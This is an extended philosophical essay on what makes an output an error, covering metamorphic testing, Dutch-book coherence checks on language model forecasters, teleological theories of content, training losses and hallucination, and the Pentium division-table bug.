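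That much seems right, but an exception need not be a mistake. A list of the days in February for each year from 1880 to 1916 has 29 for every fourth year except 1900, which has 28. The short description is again a rule with one exception, and in the Gregorian calendar the exception is correct, because that calendar omits the leap day in most century years. But Russia used the Julian calendar until 1918, and there February 1900 had 29 days. In a Russian almanac of the period, the same list, with the same shortest description, would contain a mistake.

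Simplicity is still good evidence when we know how somebody made a table. People who calculate by hand make isolated slips fairly often, and hardly anybody wants a table of cubes with one exception, so 127 is very probably a slip. But this is an inference about what the compiler was trying to do, and simplicity alone doesn't settle that, just as it didn't settle what an agent wanted.

### Testing programs without the right answers

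Software testers face the same difficulty, known as the test oracle problem, whenever they have outputs but no answers to compare them with. A test oracle is whatever supplies the correct answer. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker drew attention to programs that have no usable oracle, often because people wrote them to find answers they could not get any other way.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed a way round it in a 1998 technical report, which they later posted online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). The tester checks a relation between several outputs instead of checking one output alone. *Datamorphic Testing* (2019) gives a typical relation for the sine function, sin(x) = sin(π − x), or sin(180° − x) in degrees. If a program returns 0.64 for 40° and 0.46 for 140°, the tester can tell that it is faulty without knowing the correct value of either sine. A single relation can serve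 for millions of automatically generated tests, as *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out, and Meta, NASA and Google have all used the method.

Passing such a test proves much less than failing it. *PSALM* (2025) describes a more demanding relation, sin(x + y) = sin(x) sin(90° − y) + sin(y) sin(90° − x), which takes five runs of the program to check. A program that returns 0 for every angle satisfies both relations, and so does one that mistakenly returns the sine of five times the angle. The second program gives −0.34 for both 40° and 140°, where the right answer is 0.64.

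The relations do not come from the program's outputs either. Chen, Cheung and Yiu acknowledged that their method generally requires "problem domain knowledge", which in this case is trigonometry. For the fire bell described earlier, the relevant knowledge is that the three smoke sensors have equal standing, so exchanging two of their readings should not change the output. The changed table breaks this rule because it gives 0 for 011 but 1 for 101 and 110. A tester could discover the fault this way without knowing that the engineers wanted a majority vote. But if the first bit records a chair's vote, the inputs do not have equal standing and the table contains no error.

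The broken rule also doesn't determine which entries to change. Changing the entry for 011 restores the majority function, but the sensors would also be treated equally if the entries for 101 and 110 were changed instead, so that the bell rings only when all three sensors report smoke.

If a relation doesn't suit the function, the damaged table can even fail it less often than the intact one. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) describes a well-known test for linear functions, which here are functions that report whether a fixed selection of input bits contains an odd number of 1s. The tester picks two inputs at random, adds them bit by bit without carrying, and checks that the table's output for the sum equals the sum of its outputs for the two inputs, added the same way. Linear functions always pass, and only tables close to a linear function pass with high probability.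 The test can therefore show that a table is nearly linear, but not which linear function it resembles or whether anybody wanted a linear function. When we apply it to all 64 pairs of inputs for the fire bell, the intact majority table fails on 24 pairs and the damaged one on only 18.

Language makes it harder to choose relations that hold. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from earlier research and used 36 of them to run about 560,000 tests on three language models. On average, 18% of the tests failed. In one failure, GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and it changed its answer from "neutral" to "entailment" when the input was paraphrased. The first answer was correct, but a person had to read the sentences to find that out. The researchers examined 937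 violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. In most of the others, the model's answers broke the relation, but the relation was a poor guide to what the answers should have been.

### Prices that guarantee a loss

Betting prices seem to offer a cleaner case, because some combinations of them guarantee a loss. Suppose a machine uses a lookup table to decide what to pay for bets that return 1 if they win. It pays 0.60 for a bet on rain tomorrow and 0.60 for a bet on no rain. If somebody sells it both, it pays 1.20 and gets back 1, because exactly one bet wins. It loses 0.20 whether or not it rains, and we can work this out without a forecast.

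Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a list of prices allows a Dutch book if and only if the prices do not fit any assignment of probabilities. Andrews (2026) emphasises in *Revealed Rationality* that this makes the test exhaustive. If no combination of bets guarantees a profit against the listed prices, no further test of those prices can show that they break the rules of probability.

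Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the theorem to measure how incoherent a set of prices is. Let p_i be the price of bet i, and let M_ij be 1 if bet i wins in outcome j and 0 otherwise. An opponent stakes an amount b_i on each bet, with a negative amount for betting against it. The measure is the largest profit that the opponent can guarantee per unit of total stake:

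max over b (with Σ|b_i| ≤ 1) of min over j of Σ b_i (M_ij − p_i)

For the rain prices, the best plan is to stake half a unit against each bet, which earns 0.10 whether or not it rains. Andrews and Sarkar prove that this profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent list, where distance is the largest change to any one price. Here the nearest coherent list is 0.50 and 0.50, which changes each price by 0.10.

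The guaranteed loss follows by arithmetic if the numbers are prices at which one party will trade. But a table with the rows "rain, 0.60" and "no rain, 0.60" could also list what a kiosk charges to rent out an umbrella on wet days and a deckchair on dry ones, in which case nothing is wrong with it. Or it could list the prices that two different bookmakers will pay. A seller could still profit by selling one bet to each, but neither bookmaker would be certain to lose. Andrews similarly argues that, for language models, the test applies to answers we attribute to a single agent, and that it is unclear whether a model's probabilities should agree when it plays different roles.

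Treating the numbers as somebody's beliefs requires a further assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a similar case, in which a person has a degree of belief of 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation, on the assumption that the person will pay 0.51 for a bet on each. Without some such link between belief and betting, the sure loss is evidence only about the bets.

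Prices that pass the test can still be terrible. If the machine paid 0.95 for a bet on rain and 0.05 for a bet on no rain every day in the Atacama Desert, nobody could guarantee a profit against it, though anyone who knew the local climate would expect one. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is perfectly coherent but certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%.

### Consistency checks on AI models

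Researchers now use this reasoning to look for mistakes in AI models when they cannot grade the answers directly. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed the general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The tester chooses inputs whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even if the tester doesn't know those answers. If the model's answers aren't related in that way, at least one of them is wrong.

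Fluri and colleagues first tested chess, where the best programs play far better than the people checking them. Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Rotating or reflecting a position with no pawns and no possibility of castling doesn't change the game. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's ratings across orientations. The ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. When the researchers searched for failures instead of sampling positions at random, they found up to nine times as many.

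The researchers also asked language models for forecasts and bail decisions. They used 175 pairs of opposite forecasting questions, for which the two probabilities should add up to 1. The sum was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of pairs for GPT-4 and 52.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. In 78 of 1,560 bail cases, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail to a suspect but changed its decision when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

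The standards behind these checks differ in how easily someone could reject them. The chess check follows from the rules of the game, if Leela's numbers are ratings of positions. The bail check depends on the principle that a worse record should never help a suspect. Most people would accept that, but it is a judgment about justice that the researchers supplied.

Fluri and colleagues write that when two forecasts conflict, at least one is wrong, "but we cannot know which one, a priori". In one of their chess examples, taken from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put the chance at 0%. It was impossible to tell from the two numbers alone whether the first estimate, the second or the choice of move was at fault. Looking at the board showed that the move was a blunder, because it gave White an opportunity to checkmate.

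Later studies measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could make from it. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten checks to a range of models. They counted a failure when the forecasts were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. The reasoning model o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of pairs drawn from forecasting websites. More inconsistent models were generally less accurate, and the correlation between overall betting profit and forecasting error was 0.62 on questions from the websites and 0.49 on questions based on news articles.

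That correlation makes inconsistency a useful warning sign, but a forecaster can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes three of their ten checks. They also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove inconsistencies. It did better on the checks it was adjusted for, but it did not reliably do better on other checks or make more accurate predictions.

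Recent models still fail such tests. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for probabilities about the next day's return on a share. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, and asked about each event in a separate session. They did this for 100 combinations of share and date. The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

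The test doesn't require outcomes, so the researchers could also apply it to returns ten years ahead, where GPT-OSS-120B's answers gave a guaranteed profit of about 0.008. Random variation doesn't seem to explain that model's incoherence, since the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the next-day questions. But when the researchers put all 14 questions in one query, the incoherence almost disappeared. The result therefore depends partly on treating answers from separate sessions as one forecaster's, which someone who relies on the model for several decisions would have to do.

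*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) shows why an inconsistency is much easier to detect than to repair. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The second event cannot be more likely than the first. Moving both forecasts to 45% removes the conflict with the least total adjustment. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it wrong. The two forecasts contain no extra information to show which one is wrong, unlike the table of cubes, which had eleven entries to fit four unknowns.

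Yuan and colleagues then tested several repairs on a forecaster built from GPT-5.1, using 1,587 questions. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every violation and improved the score by 2.8%. Having a language model with no special training reconcile the forecasts also removed every violation but made the score 4.0% worse. The most accurate method left some inconsistencies in place and improved the score by 9.3%. It used a model trained on the outcomes of earlier questions and given the reasoning behind each forecast. Without that reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%.

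## Errors judged by purpose, use and selection

The entry 127 was a misprint because whoever compiled the table meant to list cubes. Many philosophers extend this thought to every kind of system, holding that a system makes an error when it fails to meet a standard that comes from its designers, its users or the process of selection that produced it. The standard lies outside the mapping, and the system doesn't have to represent the standard or itself. This view fits the misprint and the fire bell well, but it is harder to apply when a system's purpose has changed, when it never had one, or when its makers and users want different things.

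### A coin detector in Panama

*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes a drinks machine with a coin-testing device, which Dennett calls a two-bitser. A US quarter normally puts the device into a certain physical state, Q, and the machine accepts the coin. But some metal discs, or slugs, put the device into state Q as reliably as quarters do, and the laws of physics explain both responses equally well. We call the device a quarter detector, and treat its acceptance of slugs as a mistake, only because its designers, owners and users want it to accept quarters.

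Suppose somebody installs the device in a drinks machine in Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa from the same stock as the US quarter. People can tell the two coins apart by their designs, but a standard vending machine cannot, because the coins have the same weight, size and composition. The device still accepts exactly what it accepted before, but different acceptances now count as mistakes.

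| Object inserted | Response | In the US | In Panama |
|---|---|---|---|
| US quarter | accepts | correct | error |
| Quarter-balboa | accepts | error | correct |
| Slug of kind K | accepts | error | error |

Dennett concludes that "nothing intrinsic about the two-bitser considered narrowly all by itself" would distinguish it from a detector the Panamanian government had specially ordered. The table also shows that a partly unknown standard can still be useful. Someone who knew only that the device was in use in one of these two countries could say that accepting the slug was an error, but not whether accepting the quarter was.

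Moving the device doesn't by itself change the standard. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the device because it could detect quarter-balboas, Dennett counts the first one it accepts as a correct identification. If the device arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones count once somebody notices how useful it is and puts it to work. Dennett adds a counter that stands at 1,435,792 after ten years of American service and that nobody resets. The counter is a crude record of the device's own past, but it makes no difference to Dennett's verdict because the new owner's choice determines what the device is for.

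### Whether human minds are different

Dennett suggested to the philosopher Jerry Fodor that the slug in the vending machine was a very simple case of misrepresentation. Fodor replied that it was irrelevant, because artefacts have only derived intentionality. Intentionality is the property of being about something. An encyclopedia is about many things, but only because people write and read it, so its intentionality derives from theirs. Fodor held that human thoughts have original intentionality, which doesn't derive from anyone's use of them. Dennett attributes the same belief to John Searle, Fred Dretske, Tyler Burge and Saul Kripke.

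The two sides disagree about what happens if we move a person instead of a coin detector. Suppose Jones travels to a planet that has no horses but does have schmorses, which only a trained biologist could tell from horses. Jones looks at a schmorse and has the thought he would have had about a horse at home. Believers in original intentionality insist that he has either a false belief about a horse or a true belief about a schmorse (or perhaps neither), however hard it may be to find out which. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact to discover, as on the coin detector's first day in Panama.

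To support this, Dennett imagines that you want to live in the 25th century and build a robot to carry your hibernating body until 2401. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and perhaps form alliances with other robots. It would almost certainly need to monitor itself, and it could report what it took its internal states to mean. If artefacts have only derived intentionality, then so do this robot's states. But on Richard Dawkins's account, natural selection built our bodies as survival machines for genes. Dennett infers that our intentionality is derived just as the robot's is, but from natural selection, which has no foresight and represents nothing.

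Critics can resist that inference, since it is odd to derive real meaning from a process that has purposes only metaphorically. Dennett replies that the chain of derivation has to end somewhere, and that it should end in something that doesn't represent anything.

This dispute matters less for lookup tables than one might expect, because both sides accept that we can identify an artefact's errors by what people want from it. They disagree about whether this is merely a manner of speaking, and whether people make errors of some deeper kind. Self-monitoring doesn't settle that disagreement. The robot monitors itself extensively, yet Dennett's opponents still deny that it has original intentionality. Dennett treats the robot's opinions about its own states only as very good evidence of what those states mean. Kripke comes closest to giving self-knowledge a larger role, because he had some sympathy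 for the idea that people know directly what they mean by "plus".

### Proper functions

Ruth Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, offers a theory of purpose that covers hearts and can openers alike. Roughly, an item has F as a proper function if it meets either of two conditions:

- It is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists partly because they did.
- It is the product of a device that has F as a proper function and normally gets F done by producing such items.

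Hearts meet the first condition. Ancestral hearts pumped blood, which helped spread the genes for making hearts. They also made a rhythmic noise, but the noise doesn't explain why there are hearts today, so making it is not their function. The second condition covers new inventions. Millikan argues that intentions have proper functions that match their contents, so a device can get its function from its inventor's intention even if it has never worked. She recalls Christopher Robin saying of his train brake, "It's a very good brake, but it hasn't worked yet". She points out that we are amused when he calls it a *very good* brake, but nobody objects to his calling it a brake.

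Millikan defines function by history because an item can have a function that it cannot perform. A broken can opener may be unable to open a can, and a diseased heart may be unable to pump. Theories that define function by present abilities have to exclude such items or treat them as borderline cases, but a broken can opener is not a borderline can opener. Similarly, after a particle strike, the fire bell's chip has exactly the abilities of a chip that gives the chair a veto. It is still a damaged majority table because engineers copied it from a majority table or meant it to be one. Its history therefore supplies the standard that, as Kripke argued, the machine's physical properties do not determine.

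Millikan also responds to the definition of a malfunction as what happens outside normal conditions. She thinks that we can specify normal conditions for mice only by looking at the conditions in which their dispositions actually helped them to survive. If normal conditions were the best conditions for survival, they would include a world without cats. If they were the average conditions for mice, throwing every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space would change what Amos is disposed to do under normal conditions.

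Words like "supposed to" can make this theory sound more moral than it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that the theory's supporters call functions "normative" only in the sense that functions allow for malfunction. A pineal gland can have the function of secreting melatonin even if it can't secrete any, and that implies nothing about what anyone ought to do. On this account, calling the entry for 011 an error states a fact about the chip's history, even if the chip has no record of it.

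### Why "fly" and not "fly or pellet"?

Fred Dretske's work on misrepresentation started from the sense in which smoke means fire. In this sense, a ringing doorbell means that somebody is pressing the button only if somebody is. If a short circuit causes the ringing, the ringing doesn't indicate a visitor, whatever the bell's designer intended. Because indication can't be false, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Such a state can misrepresent because it can fail to perform that function. The doorbell got its function from people, but for animals Dretske needed functions that don't depend on anybody's intentions.

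Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into the low-oxygen sediment they need to live. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim upwards and die. This is an error only if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are working correctly.

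Frogs raise the same difficulty. A frog's visual system produces a certain signal when something small and dark moves past, and the frog shoots out its tongue. Usually the object is a fly, but a frog will also snap at a lead pellet tossed to it. If the signal means "fly", the visual system has misrepresented the pellet. If it means "fly or pellet", it has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because adding an "or" can turn any apparent error into a correct response. We could defend the fire bell's changed table in the same way, by calling it a correct table of "majority, except for 011".

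Selection should rule out such descriptions, but its defenders disagree about what it leaves. Millikan considers the system that uses the signal. Catching prey helped ancestral frogs to survive when the signal coincided with food, so the signal means that there is frog food. Karen Neander considers the system that produces it. Selection can favour only a sensitivity that the visual system has, and a frog's eyes are not sensitive to nutritional value, so for Neander the signal means something small, dark and moving. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nicholas Agar combines the two answers, and Manolo Martínez argues for something like "fly". These proposals lead to different judgments about what counts as an error:

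| What the signal means | Lead pellet | Small dark edible moth | Experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog food | error | correct | error |
| Something small, dark and moving | correct | correct | error |
| Small, dark, moving frog food | error | correct | error |
| Fly | error | error | error |

Frogs with certain kinds of brain damage snap at experimenters' hands, which is an error under all four proposals. The proposals differ on whether snapping at the pellet in the original example is also an error.

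Paul Pietroski sharpens the disagreement with a story about imaginary animals called kimu. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see something red. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. If someone plants a red flag among a crowd of snorf, a kimu with the mutation will approach it. The brain state means "red" on Neander's theory, so it is accurate, but on Millikan's it means something like "fewer snorf this way", so it is a fatal mistake. Millikan accepts this result, although most people would probably say the kimu just saw something red.

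Dretske tried to remove the ambiguity by appealing to learning, since an animal that can keep finding new ways to detect the same thing seems to represent that thing rather than any one of its signs. Fodor objected that this requires an arbitrary line between when the animal is learning what a state means and when it can misrepresent. Dennett thinks there is often no further fact about what the state represents. Frances Egan, commenting on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, similarly maintains that no existing informational or teleological theory picks out content as precisely as we assume minds do. Mark Bickhard instead requires that the frog itself be able to detect its error.

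Accounts based on selection also have trouble explaining mistakes that never vary. A calculator whose sums are always one too low is clearly wrong if its designer meant it to add. The designer can say what it was meant to do even if it has never worked, but evolved systems have no designer to state such an intention. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that theories like Dretske's, Fodor's and Millikan's have difficulty allowing for this sort of error in experience. If objects don't really have colours, for example, our colour experiences would misrepresent them in the same way every time. But if a state's meaning depends on what regularly caused it, or on what accompanied it when it was useful, it is hard to see how it could have been wrong all along.

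### Targets and contents

In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, Robert Cummins (1996) sets aside the disjunction problem and starts from what happens when a program gets something wrong. In his example, a chess program evaluating a short sequence of moves must build a description of the position that would follow. It instead describes a different position, which is a stalemate, and therefore rejects the move it was evaluating. The description is accurate for that other position, but the program has made an error by storing it where the description of the position after the moves should be.

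Cummins distinguishes the *content* of a representation, which is what it represents (here, the stalemate), from its *target*, which is what the program is using it to represent on a particular occasion (here, the position after the moves). The target depends on the function of the part of the program that produced the representation. An error occurs when the content and the target don't match, so the two must be determined independently. If the content determined the target, the target of the stalemate description would always be the stalemate, and the program could never get a position wrong.

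This also means that an error need not be false. Cummins imagines a student who has learned that people recognise letters more easily in words than alone, and that the same is true of letters in pronounceable non-words. The student remembers only the part about words. When an exam asks for the best description of the effect, the student picks the statement that covers only words and gets the question wrong, even though the statement is true.

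The engineers' code gives the fire bell chip's output its content, so an output of 0 means that most of the sensors report no smoke. The chip's place in the alarm makes the current sensor readings its target. When the readings are 011 and the chip outputs 0, the content doesn't match the target. Neither the content nor the target depends on anything the chip represents about itself. Cummins argues that a representation can't set its own target. A sentence meaning "the Eiffel Tower is my target" doesn't thereby have the Eiffel Tower as its target, because different parts of a system could produce the same sentence for different purposes. So if engineers stored the note "this table gives the majority" on the chip, the note alone would not make majority the chip's standard of correctness.

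In a later chapter, *More about Error*, Cummins adds that some errors are forced, because none of the available representations is correct. If its target is the ordinary sum, the eight-bit adder described earlier makes a forced error when it gives 44 for 200 + 100, because it cannot represent 300. The fire bell's error is unforced, because the chip could have stored a 1.

Cummins also warns against treating "correct" as another word for "useful". A field mouse wastes some time and energy if it mistakes a crow for a hawk, but may die if it mistakes a hawk for a crow. A fast visual system that raises many false alarms may therefore serve the mouse better than a slow, accurate one, even though the false alarms are errors. This is an objection to theories that derive what a state means from the evolutionary success of using it, because those theories make it harder to explain how inaccuracy can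 be useful.

Cummins's distinction makes clear what an error consists of, but it still relies on purposes. A target depends on a function, and a function has to come from design or selection, so the old question now applies to targets. Is the target of the frog's visual system the nearest food or the nearest small dark object? Cummins conceded at the start that the new approach might just move the problem, like squeezing a balloon that then bulges somewhere else.

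### A table with no history

If standards come from history, something without a history should have none. Millikan accepts this. She imagines that molecules collide by chance and form an exact double of you. The double's heart pumps, but pumping is not its function, and the double "falls under no norms". Donald Davidson's Swampman is a better-known version, a chance replica of Davidson that his friends can't tell from the original. On the usual selection-based theories, Swampman has no beliefs, true or false.

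Many people find that hard to accept. Millikan compares their reaction to mistaking fool's gold for gold. In her view, the double has all the marks by which we recognise purpose but lacks the history that normally produces them. David Papineau replies that the theory is about what beliefs are in the actual world, so an imaginary Swampman with beliefs does not refute it. Others drop the historical requirement. Bence Nanay proposes that a trait has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. For Gualtiero Piccinini, functions are regular contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction.

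A lookup table that formed by chance is an easier case. Suppose lightning melts some sand and metal into a working chip that happens to hold the fire bell's changed column. The chip has no fitness and no goals, so Nanay's and Piccinini's proposals don't give it a function either. Any of the 256 possible columns could serve as the standard for its entries, and nobody has chosen one. So the chip's entries seem to be neither right nor wrong. If an engineer finds the chip and solders it into an alarm that should ring when most of the sensors report smoke, the entry for 011 becomes wrong at that moment, before any smoke appears. People's intuitions about Swampman depend on his seeming to think and feel, so they give us no reason to treat the chip differently.

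### Block's conversation machine

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a far larger table. Programmers list and store every possible one-hour typed conversation in which one participant comes across as sensible. Each time a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and gives the next line. No real computer could hold such a list, but Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. The machine would converse as well as a person, but Block held that it has no intelligence of its own and that any intelligence it displays is its programmers'. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how a system produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

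If the machine's clever replies are really its programmers', perhaps its errors are too. Suppose the judge asks for 17 × 6 and the machine replies "112". The answer is 102, so the reply is false however it got there. Whose error it is depends on its history:

| How "112" got into the table | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| The programmers miscalculated | The programmers made a mistake, and the machine retrieved what they stored |
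| They stored "102", and a fault changed it | The machine malfunctioned |
| They chose "112" because ordinary people make such slips | Nothing, by the programmers' standard |

The suggestion that the machine's errors belong to its programmers fits only the first row. Even there, we can blame the programmers and still call the reply wrong, just as we call a misprint an error without blaming the paper. Whether a programming mistake also makes the machine *compute* wrongly is a separate dispute.

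The third row illustrates Cummins's distinction between error and falsehood. The target was a reply an ordinary person might give, and "112" is one. A judge who wants to pass an arithmetic exam has a different purpose, and by that standard the same entry is wrong. The machine's lack of intelligence doesn't affect either judgment, because neither depends on whether it understood the question.

### When training and use disagree

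Developers of neural networks choose a numerical measure of failure, called a loss, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce it. Training resembles selection, since the network's internal states persist partly because of what they contributed to a low loss. It also resembles design, since people choose the loss and the data. Selection and design can give conflicting standards for what counts as an error.

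Suppose developers want a network to recognise horses, but the people who labelled the training photographs marked every donkey as a horse. Training then rewards the network for answering "horse" when shown a donkey. That answer is correct by the labels but wrong by the developers' purpose. Most engineers would call it an error and describe the labels as bad data.

The frog's problem can also reappear inside a network. An internal state might become active for horses and also, in night-time pictures, for cows. It could be a horse detector that is sometimes wrong, or an accurate detector of "horse or cow at night". Researchers can't decide by measuring what activates it, because both descriptions fit those measurements. But they have an advantage over biologists, because they can look up the loss and the training pictures. If the training set included cows at night, they can check whether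 responding to them raised the loss. If it included none, training neither rewarded nor penalised the response, so the training history doesn't favour either description.

Language models provide the most familiar conflict. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. The paper treats them as a special case of the errors studied in learning theory, and shows that the objectives used in training would produce errors even if the training text contained none. The analysis also covers models that reason or search for information, and it doesn't depend on next-word prediction or a particular kind of network.

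A model can score well in training and still give false answers. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model has to continue the sentence "Her birthday is" for a woman it has no information about, and that a date always follows in the training text. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the words that actually came next. Ignoring leap years, the model does best by giving each date a probability of 1/365, for a loss of about 5.90. If it puts half of its probability on "unknown to me" and spreads the rest evenly over the dates, its loss rises to about 6.59. The first model is better by the training objective, but if it picks a date according to its probabilities, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Someone who wants to send a birthday card would much rather have the second model. The results differ because training scores the probabilities, while the user judges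 the sentence the model produces.

Researchers also have to choose a standard when they define hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) studies a mathematical framework, due to Kalai and Santosh Vempala, that has no "semantic notion of truth". A statement counts as a fact if the source of the training documents could produce it, and a model hallucinates if it gives any probability to statements outside that set. For a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain is therefore a hallucination, even if it is true, and a falsehood copied from Wikipedia is not. This definition lets researchers prove theorems without first settling what is true, but somebody who asks a model a question uses a different standard.

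A theory based on design, use and selection doesn't determine which of these standards should prevail, and it may not need to. Developers who take a model trained only to continue text and offer it as a reference tool are in much the same position as the Pepsi franchise-holder in Panama. They have given the model a new purpose without changing anything inside it, so an invented birthday that used to be a reasonable continuation now counts as a wrong answer.

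## What it means for a computer to compute wrongly

In 1994, a faulty lookup table in Intel's Pentium processor cost the company $475 million. The chip used the table to divide numbers, and because a few entries were wrong, it occasionally gave a wrong quotient. Nobody disputed that the quotients were wrong, but philosophers of computation disagree about whether a machine like this computes wrongly, or correctly computes something that nobody wanted.

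### The Pentium's division table

In long division, we estimate how many times the divisor goes into what is left, subtract that many copies of it, and move on to the next digit. The Pentium did this in base 4 and got each estimate from a lookup table. The table's inputs were seven bits of the remainder and four bits of the divisor, so it had 2¹¹ = 2,048 entries, each standing for −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Negative digits let the chip correct an estimate that was slightly too high. In base 10, for example, 29 can be written with 3 in the tens place and −1 in the units place. Some entries could therefore hold either of two values without affecting the final answer, so the standard for this table doesn't always specify a single right output.

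Five entries in the Pentium's division table that should have been 2 were 0, and the chip could not recover from an estimate that bad. In *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug*, Tim Coe, a chip designer who had no Pentium, describes how he found the best-known example of the resulting errors. He studied a list of failed divisions, worked out how the circuit must operate, and predicted that it would get 4195835 / 3145727 wrong. A test at a computer shop confirmed the prediction. The quotient is about 1.3338204, but the Pentium gave 1.3337391. Multiplying the Pentium's answer by 3145727 gives 4195579, which is 256 too low.

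Pratt's analysis in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (2005) lets us follow the step that goes wrong. The chip has rescaled the divisor to about 1.5, and the remainder is about 4. The table should give 2, so that the chip subtracts 2 × 1.5 = 3, leaving 1, and multiplies this by 4 for the next step. The faulty table gives 0, so the chip subtracts nothing and multiplies 4 by 4. The result, 16, is too big for the register and wraps round to 0. The chip then continues the division with almost the whole remainder lost.

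Only about one random division in nine billion reaches a bad entry, because the remainder must first build up an unusual pattern of bits. But the risk depends heavily on which numbers people divide. When Pratt took whole numbers below 100, subtracted a millionth from them and divided them by one another, about one division in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million.

### Entries that no division reaches

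Thirty years later, Ken Shirriff examined the chip under a microscope and worked out the whole table from the pattern of transistors. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reports that 16 entries were missing, not five, but that the other 11 never affect a result. Pratt had worked from the chip's wrong answers and found that they were not enough to determine whether the table had six columns or sixteen.

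Shirriff also disputes Intel's explanation that a script left out some entries when it copied the table into the hardware. *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, published in the trade newsletter Microprocessor Report in December 1994, gave an account similar to Intel's. Shirriff found that the missing entries fit a mathematical mistake. To save time, the chip adds only the leading bits of the remainder before it consults the table, so it sometimes reads the entry just below the right one. The designers had to allow for this by lowering some of the boundaries between regions of the table. On Shirriff's account, they also lowered the top boundary of the region of 2s, which should have stayed where it was.

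The 11 harmless entries are errors if the standard is the correct boundary, because they should have been 2. They are not errors if the standard is division, because they make no difference to the result. Intel's repair favours the second standard. Its engineers put a 2 in every unused cell as well as correcting the missing entries, which also made the circuit simpler. The repaired table therefore differs in hundreds of places from a table with the right boundary and 0s beyond it, and nobody regards those differences as new mistakes. Pratt likewise describes the value in a cell that no division can reach as arbitrary. The 11 entries are still good evidence that somebody made a mistake, even though they cause no errors in division.

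The Pentium's divider produces the inputs to its own table, and no pair of numbers makes it produce these 11. A fire bell that happens to go a week without receiving the input 011 is different, because smoke could produce that input at any time.

But whether a division can reach an entry depends on the rest of the system. Terje Mathisen and Cleve Moler wrote software that checked for risky divisors and, when it found one, multiplied both numbers by a constant before dividing. This left the quotient unchanged but avoided the bad entries, so even the five harmful ones had no effect. The chip still failed to meet its specification, because its division instruction was supposed to work without help, but the chip and the software together divided correctly. Whether an entry is an error therefore depends on which system we are judging.

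Engineers can also be wrong about which entries are unreachable. Pratt points out that if they believe no division can reach an entry, they won't try to write a test that reaches it. Randomly chosen divisions are more likely to expose such a mistake, but with one failure in nine billion, engineers would need to test a very large number of them.

### Faults and false answers

In Turing's terms, the Pentium made errors of conclusion but no errors of functioning. An error of functioning requires a mechanical or electrical fault, and the Pentium had none. Its transistors worked, and it gave the same wrong quotient every time. These were errors of conclusion because people read the output as the quotient of two numbers, and under that reading 1.3337391 is false.

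Shirriff describes early Intel 386 processors that sometimes multiplied 32-bit numbers wrongly, depending on their temperature, voltage and speed, because the circuit's layout left too little electrical margin. Intel labelled these chips "16 BIT S/W ONLY" and sold them for software that didn't need 32-bit multiplication. The label narrowed what the chip was supposed to do without changing the circuit, so a chip that was defective as a 32-bit processor was acceptable as a 16-bit one.

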